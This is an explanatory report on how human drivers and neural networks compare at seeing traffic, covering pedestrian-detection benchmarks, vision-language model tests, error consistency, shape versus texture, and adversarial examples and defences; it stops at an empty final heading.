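Twenty-three people identified signs in simulated street scenes correctly 83% of the time, compared with 86% for the best small model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The signs stood 10 to 50 metres away, and there were only five possible answers. People identified the colour of a traffic light correctly 94% of the time, compared with 82% for the best small model.

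### Pedestrians

Researchers usually score a pedestrian detector by its miss rate, the share of pedestrians it fails to find. The miss rate means little without the number of false alarms, since a detector that drew boxes everywhere would miss no pedestrians. The usual summary therefore averages the miss rate at nine false-alarm rates, from an average of one per hundred images to one per image.

In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016) measured how well people do on the same scale. They asked experts to mark every pedestrian in the test images of the Caltech dataset, which was filmed from a car driving through Los Angeles. The experts saw the frames in random order, so they had to judge each one without knowing what came before or after. Where two experts marked the same images, their results differed by a single box.

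When set to find about 95% of the pedestrians, the best detectors made ten times as many errors as the experts. The detector that Zhang and colleagues examined most closely ran hand-designed filters over the image and passed the results to decision trees, rather than using a neural network. Most of the detector's false alarms came from upright things such as poles, tree leaves and traffic lights, and it often marked the same person twice. Most of the people it missed were small or partly hidden.

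Small pedestrians also tend to be blurred or low in contrast, so Zhang and colleagues checked these explanations separately. Neither blur nor low contrast was correlated with low detection scores. Small pedestrians were hard to detect because they covered few pixels, a problem that also limits wide-angle cameras at long range.

Two years later, *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection via Simultaneous Detection and Segmentation* (2018) compared detectors with people who could check both a colour and a thermal image of each scene. At about two false alarms per hundred images, the best detectors still missed eight times as many pedestrians as the people did. One advantage the people had was general knowledge, which let them tell a statue from a person.

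A neural network first beat the human baseline in 2023, when Khan, Nawaz and Dengel reported in *Localized Semantic Feature Mixers for Efficient Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Driving* that their detector had a lower miss rate than the 2016 experts on the Caltech images. These are daytime pictures of only 640 by 480 pixels, with about one pedestrian for every three images, whereas pictures from European cities in another dataset contain about nine people each.

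The standard Caltech score also leaves out the hardest cases, since it counts only people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. In the 32-pixel-per-degree camera described earlier, a person 1.7 metres tall drops below 50 pixels at about 62 metres. A driver needs 75 metres to stop from 85 km/h, so on a fast road the score may exclude the pedestrians who matter most.

False alarms also affect the comparison. At one false alarm in every ten images, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second would report three nonexistent pedestrians every second. A car that braked for all of them would be undriveable, so its software has to check detections against earlier frames and other sensors. The human experts had no such help, and they were looking only for pedestrians, which no driver can do.

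Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* that the usual scores are unsuited to judging detectors for real use. An average miss rate doesn't show which pedestrians the detector missed, and missing someone stepping off the kerb is worse than missing someone behind a fence. They instead use detailed outlines of everything in the scene to sort errors by type before scoring them. Detectors have clearly improved a great deal since 2016, but beating the human score on Caltech is weak evidence that a car finds pedestrians as reliably as a driver.

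### Scenes that move

Vision-language models let researchers ask people and machines the same questions about a whole traffic scene. The early results were poor even on simple questions. Theodoridis and colleagues asked whether a person in a real street photograph was walking left or right. People answered correctly 92% of the time. The small models scored about 50%, which is chance level, even when the walker was only 5 metres away. The large model, with 78 billion weights, scored 48%.

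The wording of a question could matter as much as the picture. In the simulated scenes, the researchers asked whether any pedestrians were crossing the road. When they reworded the question to start with "Do you see" and added "currently", one small model's accuracy fell by 33 percentage points. Another almost always answered "No" when asked if any pedestrians were crossing, but was the best of the small models at counting them.

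Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz (2026), in *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*, gave people and models short sequences of frames from a driver's view. Both answered seven questions, such as whether the car was speeding up, turning or following another vehicle. The best model, from 2025 or earlier like the others, scored 57%, and the eight people scored from 54% to 65%. People did surprisingly badly on such basic questions. Part of the reason may be an unreliable answer key, because the researchers took the answers from written captions instead of the car's own measurements.

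The gap is clearer in newer tests. *OmniTraffic* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on about 3,200 questions about road junctions. People scored 92.9% and the best model scored 72.4%. However, the pictures came from simulated junctions and roadside cameras, so they do not show a driver's view.

The closest match to a car's own view is in Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?*, published in November 2026. They showed five-second clips from six cameras around a car and asked 12 kinds of question. Among 23 models the best was GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April. It scored 80.1 out of 100 overall, compared with 88.5 for people. Some of the separate scores are:

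| Question | People | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking an object | 90.1 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| How two objects move relative to each other | 87.5 | 62.3 | 61.3 |
| The car's own motion | 88.8 | 86.8 | 86.1 |
| Matching objects between cameras | 94.1 | 76.7 | 78.0 |
| What another road user intends | 77.7 | 85.1 | 83.4 |
| What the risk is | 92.3 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
| What the car should do | 95.9 | 94.0 | 93.9 |

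The models were close to people, or ahead, on intentions, risk and what to do next, but far behind on tracking. This is surprising, because judging a risk normally requires knowing what is moving where. In an extra experiment that may explain the gap, Liu and colleagues gave the models only the front camera of the six and asked the same questions, which they had chosen because the front view should not be enough. GPT-5.5 dropped only from 92.0 to 89.0 on risk, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 100 on what the car should do. Either many of the questions could be answered from the front camera after all, or the models were relying on general knowledge of driving, such as that slowing down and keeping your distance is a good answer to most questions about traffic. Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a smaller model built for physical reasoning, scored 98.6 on what the car should do but averaged 28.1 on the questions about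 movement.

The human scores have weaknesses too. Liu and colleagues do not describe the people who took part. An AI model wrote the questions and answers, and people then removed the faulty ones, so the test may favour the kinds of answer such models give.

Liu and colleagues also compared the scores with how the models drove in a simulator. Models that answered more questions correctly generally drove more safely, but this pattern held only after the researchers excluded one model that its developers had trained to predict the car's path. That model drove well but answered questions badly. A car's perception system may likewise track other vehicles very accurately without being able to answer questions about them, so we cannot infer from the low scores of general vision-language models how well Waymo's or Tesla's software follows traffic.

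People also do better than neural networks at knowing traffic rules, which is a separate skill from sight. In the *DriveCombo* test (2026), 30 drivers answered more than 98% of a sample of questions correctly at every level of difficulty. GPT-5 pro answered 87% correctly at the easiest level and 44% at the hardest.

Many countries use video to test whether learner drivers notice danger. In the British hazard perception test, candidates watch clips and click when a hazard starts to develop, earning more points for clicking sooner. The risk questions from Liu and colleagues appear to be the closest published comparison between people and recent models, and the two do equally well on them. But the models receive the whole clip before answering, so a correct answer does not show that a model would have noticed the hazard in time to brake.

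## Do machines and people make the same mistakes?

A driver and a network can each miss five of the same hundred pedestrians, but a different five. To find out whether they see in similar ways, researchers have to compare their mistakes picture by picture, not just their scores.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann introduced error consistency for this purpose in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). For each picture, the researcher notes whether two observers were both right or both wrong. Two good observers often agree in this sense by chance, because both are usually right. The formula therefore subtracts the agreement that unrelated mistakes would produce:

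κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the observers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected by chance is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). A κ of 1 means the two always fail on the same pictures, and a κ of 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance.

If two observers are each right on 80% of pictures, then by chance both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68%. If they instead agree on 77.6%, then κ = (0.776 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.3. Over 1,000 pictures, each observer makes 200 mistakes. By chance, both would be wrong on 40 of the pictures, while at κ = 0.3 both are wrong on 88. Each observer still makes 112 mistakes on pictures that the other gets right.

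In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain κ in terms of copying. If one of two equally accurate observers copied the other's answer on 30% of the pictures and answered independently on the rest, κ would be 0.3.

Klein and colleagues also explain why a low κ can mislead. When one observer is much more accurate than the other, the weaker observer must make some mistakes that the stronger one doesn't. For a person who is right 70% of the time and a network that is right 95% of the time, κ cannot exceed 0.22, even if the person also fails on every picture that fools the network. κ is also noisy. With 400 pictures, its margin of uncertainty spans about 0.2, roughly the whole difference that earlier researchers had reported between people and machines. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 pictures and an accuracy of about 75%. When they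 recalculated the results for 52 older networks with margins of uncertainty, people still agreed with one another more than networks agreed with people, but most differences between adjacent networks in the ranking could no longer be distinguished from noise.

Both warnings apply to LAION-C, the test of unfamiliar distortions on which the best networks now beat most people. Li and colleagues put the error consistency (κ) between people and networks at 0.15 to 0.45 in one part of their paper and at 0 to 0.4 in another. Older networks scored in much the same range, so Li and colleagues conclude that newer ones have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. That is plausible for the distortions on which people and networks were about equally accurate. On the luminance checkerboard, however, the best model was so much more accurate than the average person that κ could not rise above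 about 0.03, and a low value there shows only that gap in accuracy.

### Comparing mistakes at equal difficulty

A fair comparison needs pictures that are hard enough to cause mistakes but not so hard that everyone is guessing. The strength settings of different distortions can't be compared directly, since nobody can tell in advance how much blur makes a picture as hard to recognize as a given amount of noise. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) instead measured difficulty by people's accuracy, using existing results from laboratory volunteers who had sorted pictures with 14 kinds of distortion into 16 classes.

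The scale works in two steps. Each accuracy a becomes a logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out the values near 100%. The score of a distortion is then

(average logit with the distortion − average logit without it) / standard deviation without it.

People's logits on undistorted pictures averaged 2.14 (about 89% correct), with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that cuts accuracy to 50% has a logit of 0 and so scores −7.6. A statistical clustering method sorted the scores into four regimes. Compared with undistorted pictures, people do about as well in the reference regime, moderately worse in the near regime, and much worse in the far regime. In the extreme regime they do no better than chance, and Xu and colleagues left it out of the comparison with machines.

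Xu and colleagues tested 31 models from three families. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the picture, so their early layers combine only neighbouring points. Vision transformers cut the picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with all the others. The vision-language models were versions of CLIP and BLIP. The researchers ranked the models by error consistency and by whether a person and a model that both got a picture wrong gave the same wrong answer. They divided each result by the agreement among people on the same pictures.

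Vision-language models were the most consistently human-like family. In the near regime, they and the convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than the vision transformers did. In the far regime, the transformers' mistakes were about as human-like as those of the vision-language models, and the convolutional networks' mistakes were less so. Under heavy blur and heavy noise, convolutional networks' error consistency with people was close to zero. The paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and transformers, but its abstract and detailed results match the order given here.

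None of the 31 models agreed with people as closely as people agree with one another. CLIP and BLIP are early vision-language models, though, and newer ones have come closer on at least one test. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) compared the answers of 45 models and ten people on 80 solid black silhouettes of objects. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.489. Four commercial models matched or passed that figure, led by Claude Opus 4.6. Klein and colleagues recommend using 1,000 pictures, far more than 80, so the order among the four means little.

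On the silhouettes, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than the people, but 30 of those 34 had a lower κ than two people typically have with each other. Models that matched the leaders' accuracy often made quite different mistakes. A human-like result on one task also did not carry over well to others, such as choosing the odd one out among three colours or three objects. A carmaker therefore could not conclude from a model's accuracy, or from its likeness to people on silhouettes, that it would misjudge a street the way a driver does.

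### Which wrong answer

Error consistency records only whether each answer was right. If one observer mistakes a bicycle for a chair and another mistakes it for a clock, they count as agreeing. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) examines which classes observers confuse and in which direction. For example, if a network labels 20% of cats as dogs but only 5% of dogs as cats, the asymmetry is 15 percentage points.

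With 16 classes there are 120 possible pairs. Caglar and colleagues counted the share of pairs with any lopsidedness and measured its average size in those pairs. They used about 83,000 answers from people and matching answers from networks on the same kinds of distorted picture:

| Observer | Pairs with a lopsided confusion | Average size, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 4.2 |
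| All networks together | 54% | 14.1 |
| Networks trained on one kind of distortion | 50% | 3.0 |
| Networks trained on mixtures of noise | 58% | 2.5 |

People's mistakes were spread thinly over many pairs of classes. Networks tended to concentrate their mistakes in a few classes, labelling many different objects as the same wrong thing. The most common wrong class also stayed the same from one distortion to another much less often for networks than for people. Training on distorted pictures made the networks' confusions as mild as people's, or milder, but did not spread them over as many pairs.

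Caglar and colleagues then found that the models ranked most human-like on error consistency, including CLIP, had lopsided confusions in about 50% of pairs, compared with 92% for people in the same analysis, which pooled weak and strong distortions. Models can evidently fail on the same pictures as people without making the same mistakes. These percentages should be read with some caution, because they count any difference, however tiny, and so depend on the number of mistakes. The size of the lopsidedness is firmer evidence, and it was smaller for every individual person than for the ordinary convolutional networks.

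In driving, the kind of mistake can matter more than whether a mistake was made. A car that mistakes a cyclist for a motorcyclist will still leave room, but one that mistakes the cyclist for a signpost may not. The 16 classes in these tests are mostly animals, household objects and vehicles, so we can't tell from them which objects a car would confuse.

### Texture instead of shape

The best-known explanation for the difference is that networks recognise objects by texture, such as fur or brickwork, whereas people go by shape. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues tested this with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane's outline filled with a texture made from clocks. People mostly identified the pictures by shape, while the standard convolutional networks of the time, trained on ImageNet photographs, mostly identified them by texture.

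In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) found three faults in that experiment. The texture often included pieces of outline, so it also gave information about shape. It covered the background too, so it took up more of the picture than the shape did. The volunteers answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

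Their own test removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, so it did not force a choice between shape and texture. Smoothing a picture removed its texture, and cutting it into a grid of tiles and shuffling them removed its shape. A three-by-three grid broke up the overall outline, and a six-by-six grid also broke up the parts. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

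ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, kept 80% of its accuracy without texture, so it did not depend heavily on texture. It kept only 28% when a fine grid broke up the shapes of small parts, whereas people kept 76%. The same design with modern training kept 62%, and a newer convolutional network kept 65%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks relied more on the shapes of small parts than on texture, and that better training removes much of the weakness. Their choice of pictures may have affected the baseline, because they mostly used ones that a ResNet-50 already recognised with confidence.

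A second group of researchers reached a similar view of the original test. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports a texture score of 0.77 for ResNet-50 on the 2019 pictures but 0.49 on a redesigned set.

Large models have moved even further from relying on texture. Silhouettes have no texture, yet 34 of the 45 models Athreya and Malladi tested recognised them better than people did. Texture therefore cannot account for most of the remaining difference between machines and people. It also did not predict which model families made the most human-like mistakes. Convolutional networks have a reputation for relying on texture, but under mild distortion their mistakes were more human-like than those of vision transformers.

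### Shortcuts

A broader explanation is shortcut learning, in which a network learns to rely on a feature that happens to predict the label, such as the water around boats. The shortcut works when new pictures resemble the training pictures and fails when they don't, as with a boat on a trailer.

Shortcuts can let a network score well on ordinary photographs without taking in the whole object. In the BagNet family of networks, each unit receives input from only a small square of the picture, and the network has no information about how the squares fit together. According to Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, a BagNet with squares at most 33 pixels wide still correctly classifies 61% of ImageNet photographs, which are usually 224 pixels wide and come from 1,000 classes.

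Li and colleagues suspect that background cues helped produce the best LAION-C results. Those cues would also be shortcuts, but the researchers did not test which parts of the picture the models relied on. They argue that the best models no longer depend on any single cue. A network that uses several cues is harder to fool than one that relies on a single shortcut.

Shortcut learning is hard to refute as an explanation because almost any mistake that people wouldn't make can be attributed to some unknown cue. Researchers can test it only by specifying the cue and removing it, as Burgert and colleagues did with texture.

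### How the parts are arranged

*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Nicholas Baker and colleagues, 2018) makes the most specific proposal, that networks detect the parts of an object but not how they fit together. The networks tested could use short stretches of edge and the relations between neighbouring edges, but seemed to have no representation of the whole shape.

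Baker and James Elder followed this up in 2022 with figures they called Frankensteins, made by cutting a silhouette across the middle, flipping the lower half and rejoining the pieces. This kept the local features but changed their arrangement. People had trouble recognizing the altered figures, but the networks did not, apparently because they had not been using the arrangement. Changes meant to make the networks more brain-like did not make them use it, and none of the networks accurately predicted people's answers on individual trials.

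Elder linked the work to traffic in a York University press release, *Study* (2022). In a busy street, vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians partly hide one another, so they reach the driver's eye as jumbled fragments. The brain has to work out which fragments belong together before it can identify and locate the objects. Elder warned that a traffic safety system that detects only the fragments could misjudge the risks to vulnerable road users. The experiment used single silhouettes, so the application to traffic is Elder's inference.

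Doshi and colleagues think the flipping method is too crude, partly because it does nothing to a symmetrical shape. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures, with both pictures in a pair built from the same 16 square tiles. The tiles might show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A model scores a point only if it names both pictures correctly. Guessing among the nine classes would succeed about once in 81 attempts, and tile-by-tile recognition cannot help because the tiles are identical. The BagNet that named 61% of ordinary photographs scored 5.5% on this test.

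Of the 86 models tested, the best came close to human scores. Scores depended heavily on training. Two vision transformers of the same size were about equally accurate on ImageNet, at 76% and 75%, but the first, trained on labelled photographs, scored 24% on the rearranged tiles, while the second, SigLIP, trained on pictures with captions, scored 78%. Training methods that make networks rely more on shape and less on texture barely raised the score.

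Doshi and colleagues also looked inside a high-scoring transformer for the mechanism behind its score. The score collapsed when they let each patch exchange information only with nearby patches, and the damage was worst in the middle layers. Allowing exchanges only with distant patches barely changed the score. The ability to see the whole evidently comes from combining distant parts of the picture, and some current networks have learned to do this without being designed to.

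Insensitivity to arrangement does not seem to be the main reason networks make different mistakes from people. SigLIP overcame it, and a SigLIP model of the same size was more accurate than people on Athreya and Malladi's silhouettes, but its pattern of mistakes had little in common with people's. Earlier networks did handle arrangement poorly and rely on small details, but fixing both does not seem to be enough to make a network fail like a person.

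### Training networks on human judgements

Ordinary training gives a network no information about which mistakes people would find understandable, so some researchers have added it. The simplest way is to replace the single correct label with the spread of answers that people give. Suppose 70% of people call a blurry animal a cat and 30% call it a dog. The loss for that picture becomes −(0.7 ln q₁ + 0.3 ln q₂), where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities the network gives to "cat" and "dog". A network that gives 99% to "cat" and 1% to "dog" has a loss of 1.39, while one that matches the 70/30 split has a loss of 0.61. Joshua Peterson and colleagues reported in 2019 that training on people's uncertainty makes classification more robust.

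Later attempts to bring networks closer to people use more than labels. In 2022, Thomas Fel and colleagues trained networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people had marked as important. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a model to pick the odd one out of three pictures as people do, then used it to adjust other networks. Xu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that bringing networks closer to people makes them more robust.

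It is less clear whether networks trained on human similarity judgements also make the same mistakes as people. Caglar and colleagues list them among the cases still to test. Training on distorted pictures instead made networks more accurate, but they still confused objects in different ways from people. Elder has suggested that networks may need to learn a wider range of tasks than naming objects before they become as sensitive to whole shapes as people are.

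### What different mistakes mean for a driver

Error consistency determines how well a driver and a car's network can cover for each other. If each misses a half-hidden pedestrian in a share e of scenes, both miss in a share

e² + κe(1 − e).

For e = 5%, the effect of error consistency is large:

| Error consistency | Both miss the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 scene in 400 |
| 0.3 | 1 scene in 60 |
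| 0.6 | 1 scene in 32 |
| 1 | 1 scene in 20 |

At an error consistency of 0.3, which is within the range for LAION-C, a driver and a network together would miss a third as many pedestrians as either would alone. They would miss far fewer if their mistakes were fully independent. This estimate assumes that the driver is always watching and overrules the car whenever the two disagree. It also uses a value measured on pictures of objects, since none of these studies measured error consistency in traffic.

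It is hard for the driver to know when to step in. People can tell when a scene is hard for other people, because it is hard for them too. A driver in thick fog expects trouble and slows down. Xu and colleagues found that one person's mistake on a distorted picture predicts another person's answer better than it predicts any model's. They therefore argue that a machine with human-like mistakes is easier to predict and trust. If the car misses a pedestrian in clear daylight, the driver has had no reason to expect trouble. Experience with the car helps less if the network's typical wrong answer changes with the conditions, as it did in Caglar and colleagues' tests.

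If networks were more human-like, the driver could therefore foresee the car's failures more easily, but more of those failures would happen in scenes where the driver was failing too. The benefit mostly disappears in a driverless car, because there is no driver to foresee the failures.

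## Why can a tiny change to an image fool a neural network?

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a neural network gets it wrong, even though people can still recognise the picture. Researchers call the alteration a perturbation. For example, two photographs of a pedestrian can look identical to a driver, but the network may label one of them a lamp post with near certainty.

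According to Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, researchers had already described attacks on an email spam filter before anyone tried this on modern image networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the weakness there and coined the term. Instead of adjusting a network's weights to suit the pictures, as training does, they kept the weights fixed and adjusted the picture. For a picture x and a wrong label l, they looked for the change r that would

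minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l.

Here f(x + r) is the network's label for the altered picture, and ‖r‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, measures the size of the change. The search was approximate, but it succeeded for every picture on every network studied. AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

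Random changes to an image do far less damage than changes designed to fool the network. In one experiment, a network still identified 51% of handwritten digits correctly after so much random noise was added that people could hardly read them. Changes about one-sixteenth as strong, but designed for that network, reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise in a car's camera will therefore almost never produce an adversarial example.

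### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples fool neural networks because the networks are too close to linear. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier thought of these examples as rare pockets among the possible images, and many researchers had blamed the highly curved functions that deep networks compute.

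A linear score multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The attacker lowers the score most by raising inputs with negative weights by ε and lowering those with positive weights by ε. These changes add up to a drop of ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of inputs.

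A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and let ε be 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary digital image can record. With the signs chosen to do harm, the score moves by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

With random signs, most of the changes cancel out. The typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

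√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

The usual formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) converts the score s into a probability of "pedestrian", so a score of 2.94 gives 95%. The random change leaves the probability at about 95%, while the chosen one cuts it to 5%, even though both change every pixel by the same invisible amount.

The gap between the effects of chosen and random changes widens as images get larger. Doubling an image's width and height gives the network four times as many inputs. Even if the weights halve, so that random noise has the same effect as before, a chosen change moves the score twice as far.

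A real network is not one weighted sum, but an attacker can treat it as one for small changes. In place of the weights, the attacker uses the gradient, a list of how fast the network's error rises as each input increases. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the image, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus sign of each value in that gradient. Training software already computes gradients for the weights, so computing them for the pixels takes little extra computation. In a well-known example, a change of this kind made the network GoogLeNet label a panda as a gibbon.

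The recipe is exact only for a linear score, so its success on deep networks is evidence that they behave almost linearly. A deep network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%, when each pixel was shifted by up to a quarter of the range from black to white. People can read such digits easily. When Goodfellow and colleagues steadily increased ε, the network's scores changed in nearly straight lines and its wrong answer stayed the same over a wide range. If the network failed only in rare pockets of possible images, its answer would have kept changing back as ε increased.

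Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried radial basis function networks, which respond only near points they have learned. These networks still got more than half of the altered digits wrong, but their average confidence in the wrong answers was only 1.2%. Deeper versions that could resist attack were hard to train.

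The linear account explains how thousands of invisible changes can have a large effect. It doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns people ignore, and the worked example assumed such weights.

### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that tiny changes can fool a network by altering patterns that carry real information. A photograph of a frog may contain faint regularities that are common in frog photographs and rare in others. People don't notice them, but they help a network lower its loss.

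Ilyas and colleagues define useful and robust features for the case of two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f(x) is any number that can be calculated from a picture x. It is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, meaning it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed small change to each picture. Useful features that fail this test are "non-robust", and Ilyas and colleagues argue that attackers exploit these.

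They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the photographs.
2. They altered each training photograph slightly until that network gave it a particular wrong label. All the dogs, for instance, might become "frog".
3. They relabelled the photographs to match, so that to a person every label looked wrong.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on untouched photographs with the correct labels.

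A network that had learned what people see in those pictures would call every dog a frog and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally. When the researchers chose the wrong labels at random instead of by a fixed rule, the score was 63.3%. The invisible changes must have contained information that also helps identify real frogs.

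In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the features that an attack-resistant network relied on. A network trained in the ordinary way on those pictures was also fairly resistant, so the weakness comes partly from the data.

Gabriel Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several published replies, pointed out that when the wrong labels are random, a small alteration can add a little of a feature that people do use, and the new network could learn from that. The original researchers answered in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that the fixed-rule version excludes this explanation, because there the visible features point firmly to the wrong class. Their answer seems right, and it makes the lower score, 43.7%, the more convincing one.

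Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) showed that a network trained on unaltered pictures, all of them mislabelled, can also do well on real ones. On this view, the experiment with altered pictures is one case of a network learning from another network's errors. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the errors contain information about features. If a mediocre network calls green pictures frogs, a new network trained on its answers will connect green with frogs, which is often correct.

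The most serious challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples that contained no such information. The method searches for a change that fools one network while ten others, trained for the same task, still give the right answer. Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment with both kinds of example, using larger changes than Ilyas and colleagues had. The table shows how often the newly trained network gave each answer on untouched photographs:

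| Training pictures | Correct class | Class that the false labels taught |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial examples | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's examples | 2.5% | 75.9% |

When trained on Nakkiran's examples, the new network learned only the false labels, so some adversarial examples are simply faults of one network. Nakkiran also trained a network to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple brightness rule would withstand changes of 0.9 on that task's scale, but the network, which had memorised the wrong labels, was fooled by changes of 0.01.

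Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They had meant only that enough adversarial examples come from useful features that fixing faults in training will not remove the problem. A later paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), objects to the word "useful" and proposes measuring a feature's usefulness across several ways of training networks, whereas Ilyas and colleagues had used only one.

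Adversarial perturbations may also be less foreign to human vision than they look. For *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) used 270 networks to make perturbations for the same picture, then averaged them. A single network's perturbation looks like noise, but the average often showed the outline of the object with its brightness reversed, as if cancelling it out. People who saw only the averaged perturbations picked the right object from 20 options 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A perturbation therefore contains some features that people also use, hidden by noise specific to each network.

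The linear and feature-based explanations are compatible. A network's near-linearity lets tiny changes add up, and the features in the data help determine which changes fool it. Nakkiran's examples show that the network's own quirks also contribute. No experiment described here measures how much of the weakness each cause accounts for.

### Why one network's examples fool another

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's design and weights and can calculate its gradient directly. A black-box attacker can only observe the network's outputs, but an attack is often still possible because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that those made for one network also fool others.

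Szegedy and colleagues used handwritten digits to test whether altered images made to fool one network would also fool another. Images made for a network with two layers of 200 units fooled a smaller network, with two layers of 100 units, 20.3% of the time. Images made for the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Random noise, even when larger than these alterations, never fooled either network. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes a single, nearly invisible pattern that fools a network on most photographs and also works on other networks.

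Goodfellow and colleagues explain transfer by saying that networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, and so similar functions. A change that raises one network's error therefore tends to raise another's. They tested a deep network and a simple linear classifier on altered images of digits. When both were wrong, the two gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to shared features instead. They trained five network designs on their mislabelled pictures, and the designs that learned most were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's results fit the same pattern. Standard adversarial examples transferred to a new network 52.1% of the time, and a network trained on them learned something about the real classes. Nakkiran's own examples transferred only 0.8% of the time, and a network trained on them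 learned almost nothing.

Perturbations transfer much better when they combine many networks. Menn and colleagues tested theirs on four networks that averaged 81.8% accuracy on unaltered pictures. A perturbation from one network cut that to 63.3%, even though that network was one of the four. A perturbation averaged over 270 other networks cut it to 13.2%.

Carmakers cannot rely on keeping their networks secret, because an attacker can download or train similar ones and develop an attack on those. Cars of the same model also tend to run the same software, so a picture that fools one will probably fool the rest. An invisible change is still an unlikely way to cause a crash, because the attacker would have to alter the image data between the camera and the network. Someone with that much access to a car's computer could probably interfere with the steering directly. Altering a sign or the road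 surface needs no such access, but the change must still fool the network after the camera captures it.

### Training on the attacks

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network while they train it and have it learn the right labels for the altered pictures. In symbols, they look for the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) ],

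where no element of the change δ may exceed ε. The inner step finds the most damaging small change to each picture, and the outer step adjusts the weights to cope with it. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 builds each change in ten steps of 2/255 per input, trimming the total to at most 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. The ten extra calculations make each round of training about nine times as expensive.

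Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version that used their one-step method. A network's error on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its error on normal digits also fell slightly. Its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Training on pictures with random noise barely helped, leaving the error on altered digits at 86% or more.

Many other defences failed soon after publication. Wiyatno and colleagues describe one leading method that a new attack broke within a year, and several defences failed shortly after a major conference accepted them in 2018. Those methods relied on gradient masking, which hides the gradient an attacker would follow but leaves the weakness in place. Researchers now usually report scores under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, and compare them on the public leaderboard *RobustBench*. AutoAttack lowered almost all the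 scores that earlier papers had claimed.

### Current scores and their cost

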